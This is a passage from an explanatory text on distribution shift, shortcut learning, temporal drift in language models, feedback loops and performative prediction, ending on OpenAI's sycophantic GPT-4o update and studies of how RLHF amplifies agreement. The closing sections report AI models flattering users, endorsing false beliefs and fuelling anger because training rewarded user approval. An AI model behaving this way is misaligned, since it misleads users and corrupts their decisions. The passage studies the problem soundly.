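*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for shortcuts inside a model. The method finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a word, then calculates how strengthening that pattern would change the answer. In tests with artificial images, it correctly identified the effect of a misleading feature 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations. On chest X-rays, a multimodal model relied on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor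 leads. Patients have these because a doctor was already worried about them, so the wires reflect the doctor's concern, as the blood test at 4 am does.

### Adding hospitals or erasing their traces

Training data from several hospitals helps most when the outcome is about equally common in each, as in the balanced experiment by Zech and colleagues. Developers can select or reweight cases to balance the rates. They also need to test the model on a hospital that contributed no training data, since a random held-out sample from the training hospitals contains the same shortcuts.

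A broader collection may also lead a model to represent the same content in the same way everywhere. Luu and Tuchinov tentatively suggest this is why the two models pretrained on many organs succeeded. The two pretrained only on brain scans did not do significantly better than a network with random parameters.

Erasing the traces of the source afterwards worked badly. Luu and Tuchinov applied four standard removal methods to all eight sets of lists. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the MRI sequence on unseen data, and seven made it significantly worse, because the numbers that identified the data set also carried information about the sequence. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a hospital's identity can correlate with how severe its cases are, so forcing a model to ignore that identity may remove legitimate information.

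Changing the model itself has been more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a robustness index that measures whether the images a model treats as similar share a tissue or cancer type, or only a medical centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised this index by 0.048 to 0.366 for every pathology model it tested, and the models still separated tissue types almost as well. But the index measures similarity between images, so a higher score does not guarantee correct diagnoses at a new hospital.

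### Recording the gaps, or filling them on purpose

A simple way to handle missing values is to add a column that shows whether staff measured each value. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that this generally worked better than estimating the missing values when the task was to predict bloodstream infections. The column lets the model use the doctor's decision to take a measurement and distinguish a zero that fills a gap from a recorded heart rate. It does not recover the missing value, so it cannot correct an estimate of the population's average blood sugar.

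Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. The bank could approve a random 80 of the 800 applicants whom its officers would refuse, and about 32 of the 80 would default. Counting each one as ten people gives an estimate of 320 defaults among the 800, and so the correct 34% for everyone with an irregular income. That 34% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the bank has to pay for the bad loans. Caruana and colleagues note that in medicine it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get unbiased data, and no hospital could send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random.

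Without an experiment, analysts have to rely on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by making the same two assumptions that reweighting needs: selection must not depend on the outcome among cases with the same recorded characteristics, and no kind of case may be missing. The bank's data violate the first assumption because the officers saw plans that the form did not record. The pneumonia data in the earlier example violate the second because no patient with asthma stayed at home.

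If the assumptions fail, the data may still give a range. The bank knows that 20 of its 1,000 applicants defaulted but has no outcome for 800 others, so the true rate lies between 2% and 82%. That range is too wide to be of much use to a lender, and narrowing it requires outside knowledge. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) draws on doctors' judgments of whether certain neurological patients would probably have recovered, which treatment decisions had made impossible to observe. The study evaluates models separately on these cases and on those with a known outcome, so that the judgments aren't mistaken for observed outcomes. However, if the experts reason like the doctors who made the original decisions, they may repeat the same mistakes.

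### When the traces are worth keeping

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of record-keeping as noise. For 127 of the 210 tests with a previous result for comparison, a model that used both the result and its timing predicted survival better than a model that used only one of them. The time when a doctor orders a test can reflect the doctor's experience and a physical examination, and discarding it would lose that information.

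Whether a pattern is an error also depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. Patients with asthma receive intensive care, so the insurer should expect fewer deaths among them. The same prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care, because patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that lowers their death rate.

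These signals are useful only while the hospital practices that produce them stay the same. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on them might work only at the two hospitals in the study, and would need updates as practice changed. If a hospital began drawing every patient's blood at 4 am to have results ready for the morning round, the hour would no longer distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, and the model would rate healthy patients as in danger. Even if practice stays the same, a model that relies on urgent orders may help the doctors who placed them very little, because its warnings partly repeat what they already suspected.

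## Why does a trained model lose accuracy as the world changes?

Training fixes a model's parameters, but the people and events it makes predictions about keep changing. Google Flu Trends was an early and widely discussed example. The CDC counts doctor visits for flu-like illness and publishes the figures after a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google began estimating those figures from recent searches.

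Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches in the United States, tested how closely each one had followed the CDC's past figures, and kept the best 45. Let $Q$ be the share of all searches that belong to this group, and $I$ the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The model was

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \alpha \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to the CDC's figures and $\varepsilon$ is the error. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had kept out of the fitting, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

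With so many candidate searches, some match flu rates by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball follow the flu because both are in season in winter, so the engineers left them out. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the model still missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and Google recalibrated it. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. During the 2012–13 season, they reached more than double the CDC's figure and put the peak three weeks late.

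The formula assumes that sick people keep searching in the same way. In 2011 Google started suggesting related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". If a suggestion leads each sick person to make two flu searches instead of one, the share of flu searches doubles. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the estimate roughly doubles too, although no more people are ill. This is concept shift, because the same share of flu searches now corresponds to less flu. The test on later weeks could not reveal this shift because those weeks came before Google's changes.

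The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, rose and fell with the model's errors. Alarming news reports may also have led healthy people to search, but those reports can't explain two years of overestimates. Google never published the 45 searches, so outsiders could not check which ones had changed.

Google Flu Trends did much better in other seasons. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) compared its estimates with the CDC's preliminary figures, which were all that health officials had at the time. Measured against the final figures, Flu Trends had a mean squared error 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures in five seasons, and 33 times in 2012–13. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

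### How quickly web text changes

Language models depend on a much broader set of patterns, and those change too. Thomas and colleagues measured the effect by training a separate model on each year of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which together cover crawls from 2013 to 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and was trained on 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each model on held-out text from every year of the same training set.

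Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so the raw loss would mix up difficulty with change. They therefore compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

If a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and one trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.00 on the same text, the first model's excess loss is 0.10, regardless of its loss on 2015 text.

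In all three training sets, the excess loss was small when the training and test years were close and grew smoothly as the gap widened. It grew faster when the test text came after the training text than when it came before. This is probably because people keep writing about the past and old pages stay online. A 2021 crawl therefore includes text about the events of 2015, but a 2015 crawl can't include anything about the pandemic. Developers always have to deal with the harder direction, because people use a model after its training data has been collected.

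These years are crawl dates. As Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TiMoE*, a page's crawl date often differs from the date it was written, so each year's text includes older pages. Sorting pages by writing date would probably show larger differences. But part of the measured change came from Common Crawl's wider search in 2017 and, more recently, from AI-written text. Changes in the filters probably contributed little, since the average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed.

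Thomas and colleagues measured the drift by converting documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and averaging the lists for each year. Within a single training set, the average shifted over the years by about the distance between the 2013 averages of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Choosing different years can therefore change the data as much as choosing a different training set.

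### Test scores also go out of date

A benchmark usually gives a model one score, even if its questions span many years. Thomas and colleagues split 12 dated data sets by year and month. The tasks included answering questions about news, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws. They tested 13 open models, plus six versions that reason at length before answering, and tried to predict each system's next score from its earlier ones.

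| Prediction of the next score | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

The latest year's score predicted the next year's better than the whole history of scores did, and older scores were less informative. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on citations in newer scientific papers but better on questions about newer news articles. Averaging scores over many years hides both kinds of trend.

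Even a one-point improvement can decide which model looks best. On the task of sorting scientific papers into subjects by their titles, the average of past scores favoured a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in all 11 years tested, but a reasoning version of Qwen3 was the best in ten of them. Scores from before Qwen3 took the lead dominated the average.

The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems published from 2023 to 2025. Using the latest month instead of the historical average reduced the error by 45%. The reduction was still 39% when the comparison included only months after each model's training cutoff. This restriction matters because models may have seen older problems during training, which would make their scores on those problems misleadingly high.

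### Why recent knowledge is thin

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its developers stopped collecting training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that a model is up to date until then, using monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles. It measured how well a model predicted each month's versions, and called the month with the best predictions (the lowest perplexity) the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

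RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from earlier versions. New crawls pick up old copies of articles on other websites, and deduplication misses copies that differ by a few edits or citation numbers. Since a model reproduces the frequencies in its data, four outdated versions of a sentence can outweigh the current one.

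The models trained on the Pile, an older collection, had a sharp effective cutoff of March 2020. That was the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which its developers had deliberately included three times. When researchers removed the repeats, a step that usually improves a training set, the effective cutoff moved earlier because the March 2020 copy lost its extra weight.

People also keep writing about an event for years afterwards, so the newest events have the fewest pages. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on monthly web crawls in order. The models often predicted the names in a given month's Wikipedia best after training on crawls from years later.

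A model can be current in one respect and years behind in another. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that five models whose training data ended in December 2023 best matched Wikipedia versions from 2018 to 2020. They then gave these and eight other models sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense, such as "was", or in the present or future, such as "is" or "will". On average, the year at which the preference switched was within 0.85 years of the data cutoff. The models had learned roughly what year their data ended, even though much of their text described an earlier year.

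News questions give a more direct view of recent knowledge. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have known before a particular date between 2021 and 2025. They graded each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for sudden drops. Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025:

| Date of event | Average score | Share of questions declined |
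| --- | --- | --- |
| Before February 2023 | 1.25 | 29% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 47% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95% |

Some of the first drop may reflect caution instead of ignorance, since the model also declined more questions. Grok-4 showed little such gap, scoring about 1.7 until late 2024, close to its stated cutoff. A model's knowledge can instead extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model may know about events up to a few months later, so only its release date is a firm limit. Anyone who tests a model's ability to predict events has to allow for this, because the model may remember the answers.

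### Retraining and continued training

The most thorough way to update a model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new data together, but this is expensive, and the new model starts going out of date immediately. Continued training is cheaper. It starts from the existing parameters and trains on new text. This can make the model forget what it learned earlier, because if a training batch contains only new text, nothing prevents the resulting update from worsening predictions of old text. Developers can limit forgetting with replay, which mixes old examples into the new data.

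Li and colleagues compared these methods over 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated it with a fixed number of tokens for every later month. In one version of replay, half of the tokens came from the current month and half came equally from all earlier months. In another, the tokens came equally from every month so far, including the current one, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new.

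The alternative was to train a new model about every two years, seven in all. The table gives each method's extra loss compared with a model trained on all the months together, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Total tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Equal share for each month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
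| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with shrinking steps | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| New model every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best predictions for the current month and the worst for older ones. Replay removed most of the forgetting. With replay and training steps that shrank from month to month, the model nearly matched the retrained series on old text while using 2.6 times less computing. It did better on current text, partly because a retrained model could be almost two years out of date before the next one replaced it. However, the final retrained model averaged slightly higher on 22 general tasks, at 50.6 compared with 49.3.

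How much old text to keep depends on the subject. Replaying old text improved predictions of answers about mathematics, which change slowly, and of the manual for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It made predictions worse for Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and for the manual of PyTorch, a library from 2016. Crawls from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them uses up training without helping the model predict PyTorch's manual.

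Thomas and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained models from scratch. Models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's web text and medical abstracts better than models trained on all earlier years. The restriction made no clear difference for arXiv papers. When the number of labelled examples of software flaws was limited, taking them all from the latest year raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.6 points.

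### Forgetting in a single update

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using only web crawls from after each model's cutoff, without replaying older data. They tested the models on questions that another program had generated from daily news. Scores for events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for earlier events also rose for five, by an average of 0.027. Average performance on 13 general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model.

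The small average changes conceal a lot of turnover. For true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the share of answers that changed was:

| Model | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% |

A model that guesses can change a true-or-false answer by chance, so not every change means that it learned or forgot a fact. Even so, a particular answer can change after an update while the average stays stable. Öncel and colleagues also tried up to nine step sizes for each model and reported the best result, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains. The best step size for learning news was about ten times larger or smaller than the best one for general tasks.

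These models forgot little without replay, while those of Li and colleagues forgot a lot. Öncel and colleagues suggest that their crawls already contained replay, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new and the rest led to pages that Common Crawl had visited before. But the crawls used by Li and colleagues also revisited pages, so this may not fully explain the difference. Li and colleagues also made 113 updates over 11 years, compared with a single update covering about 16 months in the other study. The two studies measured different things as well. Li and colleagues mainly measured the loss on all the text in old crawls, which includes formatting and passing topics. When tested on changed and unchanged facts in Wikipedia, their models without replay also remained competitive.

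Training a model on facts in chronological order may make it easier to update later. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) found that models trained this way needed 44% to 52% fewer steps to learn changed facts than models trained on shuffled data. The models had only 110 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the same would hold for large ones.

Another approach avoids overwriting old knowledge by never changing the parameters that hold it. Faro and colleagues trained a separate small model on each two-year period and combined their predictions, leaving out any model trained on data from after the date in question. A developer can add a model for a new period without changing the others, but each model learns from less text. The best combination averaged 49.6% on eight general tasks, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on every period.

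### Looking up current documents

Retrieval changes the model's input and leaves its parameters alone. A search program finds documents related to a user's question, and the system places the relevant passages before the question. The model then predicts an answer from both. If the latest election result is in those passages, the model can copy it without having learned it in training. The system can be updated by adding documents to the search index, which takes far less computing than training.

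This works only if the system runs a search and finds the right document. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may not detect that the answer to a question depends on the date. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed help. This level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, but the question did not indicate that the rules had recently changed, and the model answered from older, less protective American standards without expressing doubt.

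The search program is often a trained model too, so it can go out of date. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes research in which training only on new material made such models better at emerging topics but worse at historical precedents. Training on the data in chronological order while replaying older examples gave the best results.

Telling a model the date has a limited effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a different current year in the prompt, the models named that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses shifted to it in only 1.7%. An instruction can change what a model states about the date without changing the habits it learned in pretraining.

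### Detecting change in a live stream

A company that uses a model every day can look for change by comparing two time windows, such as the weeks just before the model went into use and the current week. It can compare inputs as soon as they arrive. Concept shift is harder to find, because the company has to wait for outcomes.

Suppose an online shop sells shoes and books and uses a model to predict how many orders customers will return. Customers have 30 days to return an order, and in the past they returned 30% of shoes and 5% of books. The shop handles 1,000 orders a week.

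| Week | Shoes | Books | Predicted returns | Actual returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary week | 300 | 700 | 125 | 125 |
| Sale on shoes | 500 | 500 | 175 | 175 |
| New shoe supplier | 300 | 700 | 125 | 185 |

During the sale, the share of shoes jumps from 30% to 50%. Chance would rarely move it by more than about 4 percentage points between two weeks of this size, so a comparison of inputs sets off an alarm. But this is only covariate shift. Customers still return shoes at the same rate, and the model's prediction is correct.

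In the last week, the new supplier's shoes run small and customers return half of them. The orders look just like those of an ordinary week, so the shop can't detect the problem by comparing inputs. It gets the full count of returns only 30 days after the week's last order, and by then it has made predictions for more than 4,000 further orders. The count is 150 returned shoes where the shop expected 90, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

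Checking early helps, but the first returns are a biased sample. Customers who send shoes back within a week may be those whose shoes fit worst, so the shop should compare early returns with the number it usually gets within a week. A small shop can also mistake chance for a change. If it sells 30 pairs a week, it would expect nine returns and see about 15 after the change. Even at the old return rate, it would get 15 or more by chance about once in 60 weeks, so a shop that watches many products would get frequent false alarms. Combining several weeks gives a more reliable count but delays the discovery, and it dilutes the effect if some of those weeks came before the change.

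Developers can't observe some of the outcomes they need to check a model's accuracy. A bank, for example, can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so it can monitor its model only on the applicants it accepts. Users may ask a language model who the prime minister is in the same words before and after an election, so developers can detect that the right answer has changed only by checking responses against new information, for example with newly written test questions.

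Flu Trends estimates could be checked against the CDC's figures, although these were late and initially incomplete. The CDC published a preliminary figure six days after each week ended, and final figures took at least two or three weeks because some doctors reported late. Kandula and Shaman corrected the estimates using the information available at the time. Each week, their statistical model compared recent Flu Trends estimates with the CDC's figures for the previous three weeks and adjusted the newest estimate. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures and were available sooner.

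## What happens when a system keeps learning from its users?

When Google began suggesting flu-related searches, it changed the data from which Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu. A system that keeps learning from its users constantly changes its own data through a feedback loop, in which its outputs influence what it will be trained on next.

Users respond only to what the system shows them. A video site can record whether people finish the films it recommends, but not how they would have responded to different ones. Similarly, a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approves. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes this limit for AI agents that help with office work. Developers can repeat a simulated task many times, but in real use an agent gets one attempt and one piece of feedback, and then the user may move on. The system's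 choices also affect users' later behaviour. People who are shown mostly thrillers may come to watch mostly thrillers, and the site's data then reflects a taste that its recommendations helped to create.

### Patrols that confirm their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which each ball is a recorded crime, coloured by whether it happened in area A or area B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the area its colour represents. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, but nobody records anything in the other area.

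Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. The first new ball goes to A with probability 0.6, which raises A's share to 7/11, or 64%. Otherwise it goes to B, and A's share falls to 6/11, or 55%. A's expected share is still 60%, so the false imbalance does not shrink on average. In the long run, A's share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. In 95% of cases, A ends up with between 30% and 86% of the patrols, and more patrolling does not bring that share closer to 50%.

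If the crime rates differ even slightly, the police eventually send every patrol to one area. Say an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A simplified version without random draws shows how this happens. A department makes 1,000 patrols a month, splits them evenly at first, and afterwards divides them in proportion to the previous month's records. On average, the numbers are:

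| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B 524 patrols. The department reaches that number in month 2 and then passes it, because B's records now reflect its extra patrols as well as its higher crime rate.

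Their correction is to discard some of the records. The department keeps each record from one area with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of patrols and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates, the records it keeps are in the ratio

$$p_A\lambda_A \times p_B \;:\; p_B\lambda_B \times p_A \;=\; \lambda_A : \lambda_B$$

In month 25, the department would keep 90.8% of the 9.2 records from A, or 8.4, and 9.2% of the 99.9 records from B, or 9.2. B's share of the kept records is 52.4%, so its allocation for the next month returns to 524 patrols. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the number of patrols in its area, as researchers do when they reweight a survey, would have the same effect. Both methods fail in the same way if one area gets no patrols.

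Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with figures from Oakland, California. They started it with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two areas with the most records. They generated new crimes from outside estimates of drug use, which implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the uncorrected urn moved towards sending all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. The same correction also helped a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial system, although its predictions remained noisy.

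Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the officer is. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, much closer to the right share. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they don't, and warn that their correction might not work as a result.

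### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution of data. They replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's expected loss in use, which they call the performative risk, is

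$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

where $Z$ is an example and $\ell$ is the loss. Changing the parameters now changes both the predictions and the examples.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

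Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model, but that model can still be wrong about the world. In the simplified version, for instance, when both areas have equal crime, every split of the patrols is stable, because a 90–10 split of patrols produces a 90–10 split in the records.

A numerical example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to the video site. Without recommendations, viewers finish 70% of thrillers and 30% of documentaries. The site promotes the films it expects people to finish, and this shifts their behaviour. For every 10 points by which the predicted rate is above or below 50%, the actual rate moves another 2 points in the same direction. The results for thrillers are:

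| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, trained without recommendations | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Second, retrained | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The developers would see a small drift after the first release, retrain, and soon find that the model's predictions matched the data perfectly. They would no longer see the original 70%. The optimal model has a lower error even though its predictions are 6.6 points too high, because it pushes viewers towards more predictable behaviour. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the loss, and a site that did this would steer its viewers whether or not they benefited.

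A model does not always stabilize with repeated retraining. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be congested. If the app predicts congestion, drivers avoid the road, which stays clear. Retrained on that data, the app predicts a clear road, so everyone takes it and it becomes congested. The predictions alternate forever, and no stable model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

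$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the farthest the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the examples or the parameters change. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from their best value.

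Moving the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$. That changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves the new best parameters by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this number is below 1, every retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. On the video site, each retraining divides the distance by five, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. The navigation app does not meet this condition because a tiny change in its prediction can reverse what all the drivers do.

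Where the theorem applies, the stable and optimal models are also close together if the model influences the data only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart in general. The theorem also requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data distribution depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Nobody knows the value of $\varepsilon$ for a large language model with millions of users, so the theory explains what can happen but doesn't predict whether a particular product will settle on a stable model.

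### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the cause. In the last phase of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

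Invented scores show how a useful signal can tip the balance:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the user | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Flatters the user | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

At 30%, training favours the correction. At 50%, it favours the flattery, although neither answer has changed.

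Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance. The results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence that the model was better, because the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

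Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it released the update on 24 and 25 April because of the positive numbers. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

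It is unclear from the account how large an effect the thumbs signal had, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI did not report results for a version without the thumbs signal.

### How much people reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how a preference for agreement grows during training. In an idealised version of the usual method, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ after training is

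$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ now measures how strongly training pursues it. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, the model will agree 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would still agree just 7% of the time at $\beta = 2$, so firm knowledge offers some protection.

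Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

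They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 30%. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and they did not test whether it preserves the other benefits of human feedback. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that endorses it.

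Human ratings do not favour agreement everywhere. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. The gap in this table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

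| Data set | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The large gap for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in their questions and answers, which could also explain the gap. In a separate experiment with 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A system that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more even without further training.

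Experiments have had mixed results on whether people want flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like some flattery and ordinary chatbots already supply about that much. User ratings would then keep a model from becoming absurdly flattering but would not make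 it more willing to correct people.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tested training on user reactions more directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts each:

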